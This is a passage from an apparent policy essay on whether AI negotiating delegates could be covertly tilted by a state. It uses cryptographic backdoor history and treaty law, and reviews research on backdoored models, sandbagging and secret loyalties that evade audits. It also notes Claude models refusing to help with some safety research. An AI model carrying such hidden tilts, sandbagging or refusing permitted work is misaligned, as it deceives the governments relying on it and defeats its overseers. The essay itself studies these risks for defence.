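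Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together by a fixed rule. Adding together s copies of a point P gives the point sP. Calculating sP is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from sP to s. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s, outputs most of the first coordinate of sQ, and uses the first coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

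Now suppose whoever chose the points made P equal to dQ and kept the number d. From one output, that person can recover sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part. Multiplying by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

which contains the generator's next secret. From then on, the person can predict everything it produces.

Mathematicians have proved that this back door is possible. Two Microsoft researchers demonstrated it publicly in 2007, but others had noticed it earlier. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the Canadian company Certicom knew about it by 2005, when it tried to patent both the back door and a way to avoid it. The NSA had been told by then, if it did not already know. The patent application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard did.

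Nobody outside the NSA has seen d, so the claim that the agency chose the points in order to know d is an inference, though a strong one. The agency supplied the points and never showed that it had chosen them at random. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had a programme to influence commercial encryption standards and had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. In December Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything.

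A March 2007 change to the standard is more ambiguous. In the original version, the back door was hard to exploit if a program mixed in additional data. Project Bullrun reports that the revision removed this obstacle, though the change may have had another purpose.

NIST advised against using Dual EC after the 2013 reports and removed it from its recommendations the next year. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, had used Dual EC in its firewalls with a different Q. Because whoever chooses Q can build in a back door, intruders only had to change that value. They replaced it with their own in 2012, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper did not announce the discovery until December 2015.

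A standard can spread a weakness to companies outside the home state's control. For AI delegates, the equivalent might be a widely used training dataset or test of negotiating skill that favored one state's idea of a reasonable compromise. Developers in many countries could adopt it in good faith, and a ministry that compared delegates from two countries might miss the bias because both delegates shared it. No government is publicly known to have tried this with AI delegates.

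### Huawei and the British inspectors

The inspection of Huawei's network equipment in Britain was the most thorough public attempt to check a foreign supplier's product for signs of state interference. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei owned and paid for it, but the centre's staff held British security clearances and examined the source code of equipment that British telephone companies used. From 2014 a board led by British intelligence officials supervised the centre and published an annual report.

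The early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that the centre's work had contained the risks. In March 2019 it described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. One product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, some old enough to have well-known flaws. Huawei's build process was also so disorderly that the inspectors generally could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running on British networks.

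Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, and the inspectors never publicly reported a state backdoor. This did not clear Huawei, because a careless flaw is as useful to an intruder as a deliberate one, and an intelligence service might prefer a backdoor that looked like a mistake. There was similar ambiguity in Italy, where Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Vodafone had found "hidden backdoors" in Huawei equipment around 2011. Vodafone replied that the main one was a common diagnostic tool that Huawei had failed to remove.

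Governments banned the company anyway, for reasons that did not depend on finding a backdoor. In August 2018 Australia excluded from its 5G networks any supplier likely to be subject to a foreign government's extrajudicial directions. China's intelligence law was part of the background. Simeon Gilding, a former senior official at the Australian Signals Directorate, later explained that his agency had imagined having the power to direct a 5G supplier and concluded that it could do a great deal without anyone being able to stop it. Unlike the inspectors in Banbury, who were looking for what Beijing had already done, the Australians were judging what it could do in future.

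Britain took longer. In January 2020 it decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its 5G networks and limit it to 35 per cent of the rest. In May the United States tightened its export controls to stop Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment built with substitute chips. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by 2027. Ministers expected that year's decisions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

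Critics pointed out that the bans also suited American policy and Huawei's competitors, and that European equipment has flaws too. These are fair objections to treating the bans as proof of espionage, but they do not refute the Australian argument, which would apply to any supplier whose home state could secretly direct it and whose product was expensive to remove. A government that accepted that argument for 5G would find it hard to justify renting a delegate from the same country for its most important talks.

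The case closest to diplomacy is that of the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the building had sent their contents to servers in Shanghai every night from 2012 to 2017. China called the report absurd, and the African Union's leaders publicly dismissed it. Huawei had supplied equipment for the building, but nobody has shown that the company was responsible.

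### Cipher machines and AI delegates compared

| | Cipher machine or radio | Hosted AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical test | An analyst who has the design can often calculate how many keys an attacker must try | No equivalent measure; testers have to sample its replies |
| Correct output | One for each key and message | Many defensible replies to the same question |
| Remote updates | Rare for older machines; radios need new firmware | The provider can change it at any time |
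| Single customers | Possible, usually by building or altering equipment for them | Possible by editing the instructions on one account |
| Insiders | Few at Crypto AG; many at the makers of TEA1 radios | Perhaps a handful for a hidden instruction, more for retraining |
| Harm | Mainly leaks | Leaks, tilt and withdrawal |

Checking a cipher's output can catch a departure from its specification, but not a weakness in the specification itself. Beierle and colleagues confirmed that they had the genuine GEA-1 by checking its output against published examples and commercial phones. The output matched, but the cipher was weak by design. The buyer of a delegate cannot make even this check, because no specification states what a ministry should offer for fishing rights.

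Supplying one customer with a rigged machine used to take physical work. Documents published in 2014 describe NSA employees intercepting American network equipment being shipped to chosen customers, opening the parcels, adding surveillance implants and sending them on. An AI provider could instead hide an instruction in one ministry's account, which would require no physical interception and leave the ministry no equipment to take apart if it became suspicious.

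### Where the cipher cases overstate the AI risk

Many engineers knew TEA1 was weak and kept quiet for decades, but their silence is poor evidence that a tilt would stay secret. Every company involved in weak export ciphers could point to a regulation, as ETSI still does. The engineers had signed lawful agreements and could tell themselves that customers with serious secrets would add their own encryption. An engineer told to make a delegate mislead a fishing ministry would have no such regulation to point to and no similar way to justify the work.

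A weak cipher also shows its users no sign of the weakness. Police officers whose radios used TEA1 could hear each other normally. A delegate's tilt has to appear in its advice, where an experienced official might think that a price is too low or check with another delegate. The official can also ignore the advice, whereas an eavesdropper who can break a cipher can read any message sent with it, whether or not the sender trusts the machine.

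Secrecy kept researchers away from TETRA for more than two decades, so TEA1 had far less public scrutiny before 2023 than the leading AI models have now. Millions of people question those models every day, and anyone can download an open-weight model and experiment with it for years. This scrutiny is much better at finding a general tilt than one aimed at a single account.

### Where they understate it

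A weak cipher helps an eavesdropper only if they can collect the messages, as the British found at the Washington conference. The home state can skip that step with a hosted delegate, because the provider already has the ministry's questions in readable form.

Tampering is also harder to prove in a delegate than in a cipher. Midnight Blue could show exactly where TEA1 discards 48 bits of its key, and Murgatroyd, as chair of ETSI's TETRA committee, then had little choice but to confirm it. If the island's officials recovered a record of their delegate advising them to accept $45 million, they would have the same difficulty as the inspectors in Banbury, who could establish that Huawei's code was bad but not that anyone had made it bad on purpose. If the provider had since replaced the model or deleted the instruction, the officials could not even repeat the test.

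Suppliers could not easily withdraw cipher machines they had sold. Argentina kept using its Crypto AG machines after the Falklands War, and a supplier that wanted to stop it would have had to refuse new machines and spare parts. By contrast, the June 2026 directive led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide within hours.

The greatest difference is that a weak cipher reveals what a government has decided to say, while a tilted delegate can influence the decision itself. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports that in the worst TETRA cases an intruder could also inject false messages, which could confuse the people who received them. But the intruder would be impersonating a colleague, who could deny having sent the message. A tilted delegate gives its advice openly, to officials who asked for it. If they follow it, the ministry's files will show that its own staff recommended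 the deal.

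## What tests show about national lean and hidden objectives in AI models

A ministry can test a delegate before relying on it. Most published tests of national bias measure lean, a general tendency to favour one country's positions, whatever the cause. Anyone can measure lean by asking a model enough questions. But a deliberate tilt may appear only under conditions the tester does not know about, so researchers have run separate experiments in which auditors search a model for something its makers have hidden.

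### How models vote on UN resolutions

The most detailed test of lean is the UN voting study that Chupilkin, of Oxford University, published in July 2026. He gave four models the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly had adopted since 1946 on a divided vote. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. He told each model not to assume it represented any country and to reply only "support", "abstain" or "oppose".

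The simplest comparison counts how often a model and a country agree. Score opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1. Over N resolutions, the agreement between a model's votes m and a country's votes c is

S = 1 − Σ(m − c)² / 4N

The score is 1 if the model and a country agree perfectly and 0 if they always take opposite sides. GPT-5's closest match was Timor-Leste, but the model supported 97.3 per cent of the resolutions, so it scores highly with any country that usually votes yes.

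Chupilkin therefore also used a method that scholars of international relations developed for comparing states. It gives each voter a position θ on a line and each resolution a weight β. A voter's inclination to support the resolution is

Z = βθ + chance

and two cut-off points turn Z into a vote against, an abstention or a vote in favour. A resolution that does not separate the voting blocs gets a weight near zero, so routine yes votes hardly move a model along the line. Resolutions that recur from year to year keep the scale comparable over time.

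| Model | Resolutions supported | Position, 2001–2025 | Distance from the US | Closest permanent member of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | −0.17 | 2.41 | Russia |
| Gemini | 88.5% | −0.03 | 2.27 | Russia |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | 0.24 | 2.01 | Russia |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 0.79 | 1.46 | France |

The three American models were further from the US government's positions than the Chinese model was. On the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) voted in favour, GPT-5 sided with China and Russia 96.1 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek did so 36.1 per cent of the time. A buyer who expected any of the three American models to follow the State Department's positions would have been wrong.

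Chupilkin doubts that the models share Russia's reasons. Many resolutions combine an aim that most people support with provisions that some governments dislike, and a model with no country to represent tends to approve the whole resolution. All four models supported a 2024 resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, whose preamble welcomed a draft treaty from China and Russia. Fifty states voted against the resolution. A delegate with the same tendency might approve a treaty for its stated purpose and overlook what a clause concedes, which could hurt its principal without favouring any country.

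The results depend on the method. By the simpler agreement score, the American models came closest to China instead of Russia in this century, and DeepSeek agreed with China least. Chupilkin also used only one English prompt, took one answer per resolution, and tested only resolutions that had passed. An earlier UN test, in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), found that GPT, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen all tended to disagree with China, GPT most of all. Its measure discounts agreement by chance, which lowers the score of a model that answers yes to nearly everything.

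A model's measured lean can also shift with the language of the questions. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models a standard political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. All five stayed on the economic left in every language, but their exact positions shifted, some much more than others. If a ministry tests a delegate in English and then negotiates in French, the delegate's lean may differ slightly from what the test showed.

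### Tests for Chinese government narratives

In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, published a test of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models did. The narrative test had 190 questions, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site.

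A fourfold difference can still involve small numbers. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the rate for DeepSeek's V3.1 model was 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

The evaluator had an interest in the result, since the Commerce Department promotes American technology exports. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The narrative test also looked only for Chinese government positions, so it could not have found an American lean. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but a ministry in a third country would want the same test run for American government positions.

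CAISI later found a larger effect of language in another Chinese model. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. NIST's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 covered cybersecurity, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but not political narratives.

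European researchers have found similar behaviour on the war in Ukraine, a subject closer to diplomacy. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, asked about the killings in Bucha, added unprompted that China had always supported peace and dialogue. In an audit, the group Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war and found that DeepSeek's answers varied with the language.

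But models do not always divide by nationality. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave DeepSeek more than 400 international crises to respond to. It preferred more hawkish responses than OpenAI's GPT-4o did, but its choices resembled those of Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama as well as Qwen's.

Chupilkin's study is one of the few tests of American models' national lean done outside the United States. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested American models for sabotage rather than national lean. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with some of the research. A model that passed this test could still favour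 the United States in a fishing negotiation.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

A lean could also affect the quality of a model's work on tasks that have nothing to do with politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, varying irrelevant details about who the code was for. Without these details, 19 per cent of the code had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so DeepSeek's online filters could not have caused these results.

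The Tibet result is less certain than it looks. CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times for each combination of details, so 27.2 per cent is 68 flawed responses out of 250, and chance alone would often move that figure by three points in either direction. CrowdStrike also tested 121 combinations, including the baseline. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about six of the other 120 would differ from the baseline by chance. But chance would produce these differences regardless of subject, whereas CrowdStrike names Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong among the details that made the code significantly worse.

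CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so alarming results help its business, but it doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for these groups. It thinks the model more likely learned to associate the groups' names with something bad when it was trained to follow the Party's values, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Other researchers have found that training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones.

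If the same thing happened in treaty drafting, a Chinese delegate would do worse work for a government that Beijing disliked, even though nobody had ordered it to. That government's officials would probably not notice, because they would see only the drafts written for them. They could check by giving the delegate the same task under another country's name.

### Why a lean does not show an order

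Models acquire national leans in several ways without any secret instruction. They learn from texts in which some countries' views are more common than others'. Developers then adjust them using people's ratings and written rules, and Chupilkin cites work by Bladon and Bent (2026) that attributes geopolitical bias mainly to this later stage. China's public rules on what chatbots may say are another cause. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses DeepSeek of covertly manipulating information "pursuant to Chinese law". Even if that is right, a law that applies to every chatbot is different from an order to mislead a particular ministry.

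Company policy can have a similar effect. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares the Chinese model with xAI's Grok. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The public noticed within hours because the change was crude and affected everyone.

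A buyer who finds a bias can look for signs of its cause. A lean from training data should affect all customers and appear even where the home state has nothing at stake. It should also match what the home state says in public, because that is what the training texts contain. A tilt ordered by the home state would follow what that state wants. Suppose the neighbour in the fishing talks publicly champions small catches but privately wants a large quota. If the delegate recommended a small quota, the bias might have come from the neighbour's speeches in its training data. If it recommended a large one, and began doing so only after an update just before the talks, the officials would have stronger grounds for suspecting an order. They would still need a document or a witness to prove that anyone had given one.

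A test that finds no tilt is equally limited as evidence. GPT-5's positions on UN votes were far from those of the United States, but that does not reduce Washington's legal power over OpenAI. Chupilkin also asked the questions from a researcher's account, so the test could not have revealed an instruction that applied only to a foreign ministry.

A lean that loses the buyer 5 points harms it as much as a tilt that loses it 5, but the lean is easier to correct because it stays roughly constant until the next update. Officials can compensate if they know that their delegate always estimates the neighbour's ceiling 10 per cent too low, but not if somebody keeps adjusting a tilt during the talks.

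### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. They then asked four teams to find the objective without telling them what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded by searching the data, questioning the model in unusual ways and examining its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its replies, like the customer of a hosted delegate, and it failed.

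This test involved only one model and four teams, too few to show how often auditors would succeed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. A small Claude model, acting as the auditor, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time.

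| Tools the AI auditor had | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and writing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, and adjusting the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI produced a wide range of prompts for the auditor to use. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read the model's internal activity generally did worse than the best prompting methods. Adjusting the model towards honesty made it give false confessions, which led the auditor to investigate the wrong things.

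Having the weights may still help a buyer, because anyone running them can make the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation, which commercial chat services often prevent. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor found it 51.3 per cent of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent in the hardest. An intelligence service would presumably choose the method that was hardest to detect among those it could find.

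A newer technique retrains a small part of the model to bring out hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that it worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had first screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of the conversations designed to trigger it. This result therefore applies to behaviour that appears readily when the tester knows how to prompt it, and a buyer looking for a tilt would not know how to prompt it.

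### When auditors accuse the wrong model

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a British AISI experiment on sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability during a test. One team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three honest models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditing team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, and could question all five models and examine their internal activity.

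The team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, and with permission to retrain the models, it still classified only two correctly.

Retraining was more useful as a repair than as a test. A single worked example of the right answer restored both sandbaggers to full performance, but it also improved some honest models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A ministry that feared its open-weight delegate had been deliberately weakened might try the same repair, but the result would not show whether anyone had weakened it. Negotiation is also an open-ended task, and according to UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, retraining is harder for such tasks because nobody can supply a perfect answer.

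False accusations become a bigger problem when tilted advice is rare. Suppose a ministry checks 10,000 pieces of advice, of which 10 are tilted. Its checking system catches nine of the ten but also flags 5 per cent of the honest advice, or about 500 pieces. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged items are actually tilted. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, found this trade-off when they used AI judges to look for ten kinds of hidden manipulation. More capable judges did not solve it, even though the researchers had made the manipulation obvious and confined it to single replies.

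### A loyalty with a narrow trigger

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the experiment closest to a state-ordered tilt. They trained versions of Qwen to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models encouraged such acts in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met this condition, in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations where the user lacked those views, and in at most 1 per cent where the politician was someone else.

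Lamerton and Roger then tested the models with five questioning techniques, giving the auditor more information at each stage. An auditor who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty found nothing, and still found nothing after learning what kind of user triggered it. When the auditor knew which politician benefited, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, and most of the other techniques did not expose it at all.

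A ministry already suspects that a tilted delegate would favor the provider's home state, but it does not know what would trigger the tilt. A price that is slightly too low is also much less conspicuous than a call for violence. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary with each possible trigger and comparing the results. Ten countries and 200 triggers would make 2,000 combinations. At the 20 conversations per combination that they used, the test would take 40,000 conversations, and the right trigger might still not be on the list.

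Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI rate how worrying 100 random training conversations were. When one in eight of the conversations was planted, five of the seven it rated most worrying came from the planted set. When about one in 32 was planted, one of the top three did. These are small numbers, but finding a single planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a skilled attacker could plant data that looks harmless. Buyers also rarely see the training data, since most developers keep it private even when they publish the weights.

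### How many test negotiations a buyer needs

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a delegate's tilt would lose it 5 points, as in the main bargaining example. It runs pairs of simulated negotiations with the same facts and limits. In one, the counterparty is the provider's home state, and in the other it is a country with no connection to the provider. If the delegate favours the home state, the ministry should get a worse result in the first.

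Negotiations are unpredictable, so suppose the difference within a pair varies with a standard deviation of 20. Over n pairs, the average difference has a standard error of 20/√n. If the ministry wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest delegate and an 80 per cent chance of catching a tilted one, the loss must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second):

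5 = 2.8 × 20/√n

√n = 11.2

n ≈ 126

The ministry needs 126 pairs, or 252 negotiations, if the standard deviation of 20 applies to the difference within each pair. If it applies to each negotiation separately, and the two results in a pair are unrelated, the difference has a standard deviation of about 28 and the ministry needs about 250 pairs. Either number is manageable, since Liang and Xu ran thousands of negotiations between AI models.

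The simulation has to use invented facts that are the same for both countries. With real facts, an honest delegate might accept a lower price from the home state simply because that state is known to bargain hard.

This test assumes that the tilt operates in every simulated negotiation against the home state. If it operates in only one in ten, the average loss falls to 0.5. The number of pairs needed grows with the square of that reduction, so the ministry would need about 12,500. If the tilt operates in one in a hundred, the ministry would need about 1.25 million. If the trigger never occurs in the tests, no number of pairs would reveal the tilt.

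A trigger can easily be something that occurs only in real talks, such as a negotiator's name or a phrase from the home state's confidential draft. Taylor and colleagues also note that frontier models can behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so a model might learn to be honest whenever a negotiation looks made up. The provider of a hosted delegate does not need a trigger, because it can add a hidden instruction after testing.

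Real talks offer too few cases to study. A small state might sign three important fishing treaties in a decade. Even if its officials knew what an honest delegate would have won each time, with only three comparisons they could reliably detect only a loss of about 32 points or more.

A ministry that runs the weights itself can improve its chances of detecting a hidden tilt by replaying the real questions from each day's talks with the countries' names swapped. The real drafts may contain the trigger for the tilt, and the provider does not see the replay. With a hosted delegate, the ministry would send its negotiating limits to the provider a second time, and the provider could make sure the replayed answers were honest.

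## Treaty law when a state's delegate was compromised

Suppose the island state signs its fishing treaty at $42.5 million a year, then learns three years later that the neighbour had secretly ordered the delegate to understate what the neighbour would pay. The island's lawyers would turn to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states adopted in 1969 to govern written agreements between them. The United States signed but never ratified it, although the State Department accepts that many of its provisions reflect customary law, which binds all states.

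A treaty remains valid unless a state can prove one of the grounds of invalidity in the Convention. Article 42 makes the list exclusive, and a bad price is not on it. Four of the grounds could apply to a compromised delegate:

| Article | What the state must show | Effect | Does the state lose the right by carrying on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48, error | It was wrong about a fact or situation that was an essential basis of its consent | It may challenge its consent | Yes |
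| 49, fraud | Another negotiating state's fraudulent conduct induced it to conclude the treaty | It may challenge its consent | Yes |
| 50, corruption | Another negotiating state, directly or indirectly, obtained its consent by corrupting its representative | It may challenge its consent | Yes |
| 51, coercion | Acts or threats against its representative personally produced its consent | The consent has no legal effect | No |

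The last column comes from Article 45, under which a state can lose its right to object if it learns the facts and then carries on as though the treaty were valid. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted these rules, explained in the commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that it did not want states to save up a complaint until they wished to leave a treaty for some other reason. Once the island has proof of the tilt, it should object promptly and not simply go on accepting the payments.

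### Error

Error is the only one of the four grounds that does not require wrongdoing, so it could cover a bias in the delegate that nobody ordered. The International Law Commission found that almost all past claims of error concerned geography, and most of those concerned maps. The island might have a good claim if its delegate misreported the size of the tuna stock, but probably not if the delegate misjudged the most the neighbour would pay. The neighbour could reply that this was a guess about bargaining, and that the island knew exactly how much fish it was selling and for how much.

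A loophole in the quota clause would be even harder to challenge. Article 48 covers mistakes about facts and situations, and the Commission left out mistakes of law because it thought allowing them as grounds would make treaties too unstable. A government that misunderstood the legal effect of a clause its delegate drafted has probably made a mistake of law.

The island also loses if it contributed to the error or if the circumstances should have alerted it. The neighbour would argue that renting a delegate from a firm in the neighbour's capital should have alerted the island. In a 1962 case about a temple on the border between Cambodia and Thailand, the International Court of Justice had also ruled out errors that a state "could have avoided". The Commission dropped those words because they would have left few cases for the rule to cover. This drafting history supports the island's position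 that a failure to test the delegate should not defeat the claim by itself.

### Fraud and the secret order

Fraud fits a deliberate tilt better, and Article 49 makes no exception for a victim state that was careless. The Commission meant "fraudulent conduct" to include false statements, misrepresentations and "other deceitful proceedings" that lead a state to accept a treaty it would otherwise have refused. It left the term's exact scope to later practice. Almost fifty years later, Anton (2014), in *The Timor Sea Treaty Arbitration*, suggested that a ruling of fraud would be the first known.

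Another negotiating state must have committed the fraud. An order from the neighbour's intelligence agency should qualify even if the neighbour's diplomats did not know about it, because the agency is part of the state. A private firm gave the false advice, but under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is also responsible for what private parties do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

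Fraud is harder to establish when the influence was informal. If a provider's executive tilted the delegate to please a government that had not asked for it, the government may have gained from a fraud it did not commit. A general legal duty to cooperate, like China's, shows only that the government could have asked. Article 49 does not apply if the order came from a country that was not negotiating the treaty.

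The island must also show that the tilt induced its consent. In the main bargaining example, the tilted deal gave the principal 50 and no deal would have given it 30, so the home state could argue that the principal would have signed anyway. The principal could answer that, with honest advice, it would have refused those terms and held out for 55. The second argument seems better, since the question is why the state accepted this treaty, not whether it wanted one, but the wording permits both.

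The provider and the home state would hold most of the evidence, and testing the delegate can reveal a tilt without revealing who ordered it. International judges make some allowance for this. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice accepted circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory where any direct evidence would be found. The court still required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

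### Whether software can be a representative

A state's representative normally proves their authority with "full powers", a document in which the state designates someone to act for it. Articles 50 and 51 protect this representative, and the Convention's drafters assumed that the representative was a person. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 863rd meeting* (1966), the chairman, Mustafa Kamil Yasseen, said everyone took it for granted that a representative meant "a human being capable of expressing a will". He was discussing representatives who had become insane, not machines, but the articles would be hard to read any other way.

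The question hardly matters for today's delegates, because they advise and the minister who signs is the representative. If nobody has bribed or threatened her, neither article applies, however bad the advice she received.

The island would be in a better legal position if the delegate had accepted terms on its own. Under the Convention, if someone without authority to represent a state agrees to a treaty, the agreement has no legal effect unless the state confirms it, and the government could decline to do so. But if a minister had already confirmed the deal, the island could no longer argue that the delegate lacked authority. It also could not object that its representative went below a secret limit. Article 47 allows that argument only if the state told the other side about the limit beforehand, which would reveal the same information as a leak.

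Another problem with claiming corruption is that someone must have accepted the bribe. Antonio de Luna, a Spanish member of the Commission, defined corruption as a representative's acceptance of an offer, promise or gift before giving the state's consent. Software cannot accept a gift, and although a provider can, perhaps in the form of an export licence, the provider does not represent the island.

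Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga, a Uruguayan member, thought corruption did not need its own article because fraud already covered it. The majority disagreed, but his description of fraud fits a tilted delegate well. He described a secret understanding between "an unfaithful agent" and the other party, while the state believes the agent is defending its interests. A provider could be that agent without being the state's representative. He also noted a limit in French contract law, where the contract stands if a third party corrupts the agent, because the principal must bear the consequences of choosing that agent.

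Article 51 covers personal threats, including a threat to harm a negotiator's family or expose a private indiscretion. A leak could provide material for such a threat. If a negotiator had asked the ministry's delegate about her gambling debts, and the provider's home state threatened to publish the conversation unless she signed, her signature would have no legal effect.

A threat to withdraw the delegate is different because it puts pressure on the state, not on its representative. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state obtains it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted to add other kinds of pressure, such as a threat to strangle a country's economy. The Commission referred only to force and left the precise scope of that term to practice. The conference that adopted the Convention condemned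 economic and political pressure in a separate declaration, but did not make it a ground of invalidity. Since even a threat to strangle an economy does not clearly make a treaty void, a threat to switch off a ministry's software does not clearly do so either.

### Timor-Leste and the bugged cabinet offices

Timor-Leste came close to testing these rules in a dispute with Australia over the oil and gas under the sea between them. On 20 May 2002, the day Timor-Leste became independent, the two countries signed the Timor Sea Treaty. Under it and related agreements, Australia received about 82 per cent of Greater Sunrise, the largest known deposits in the area. Two months before the signing, Australia had excluded maritime boundary disputes from the cases that other states could bring against it at the International Court of Justice.

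The Timorese were unhappy with this division, and the two governments negotiated again in 2004 and 2005. Their 2006 treaty, known as CMATS, split the revenue from extracting Greater Sunrise's petroleum equally. It also stopped either side from pressing a claim to a permanent boundary until 2057.

According to later allegations, Australia's foreign intelligence service bugged the Timorese cabinet offices in Dili in 2004, reportedly under cover of an aid project to renovate them. Australian negotiators could have learned what the Timorese ministers were prepared to accept. Timor-Leste learned of the alleged bugging from a former officer of the service, known as Witness K. The Australian government neither confirmed nor denied it.

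On 23 April 2013 Timor-Leste began an arbitration to have CMATS declared invalid. CMATS provided only for disputes to be settled by consultation or negotiation, so Timor-Leste relied on the dispute clause in the 2002 treaty. On 3 December, two days before the tribunal first met, Australia's domestic security service searched the Canberra office of Timor-Leste's lawyer, Bernard Collaery, and took documents and data. According to Anton, it also detained a witness and cancelled his passport.

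Timor-Leste took the seizure to the International Court of Justice two weeks later. Australia said that national security justified the search, and its attorney-general promised that nobody conducting the arbitration for Australia would see the material. The judges wanted more than this promise, and their interim order of 3 March 2014, *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), required Australia to keep the material sealed and ensure that nobody used it against Timor-Leste. The judges adopted those measures by 12 votes to 4. They also ordered Australia, by 15 votes to 1, not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its legal advisers about the arbitration or future boundary talks.

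The judges reasoned that because states are equal, a state settling a dispute by arbitration or negotiation would expect to prepare its case without interference from the other side. They therefore thought it plausible that Timor-Leste had a right to negotiate without such interference and to keep its legal advice confidential.

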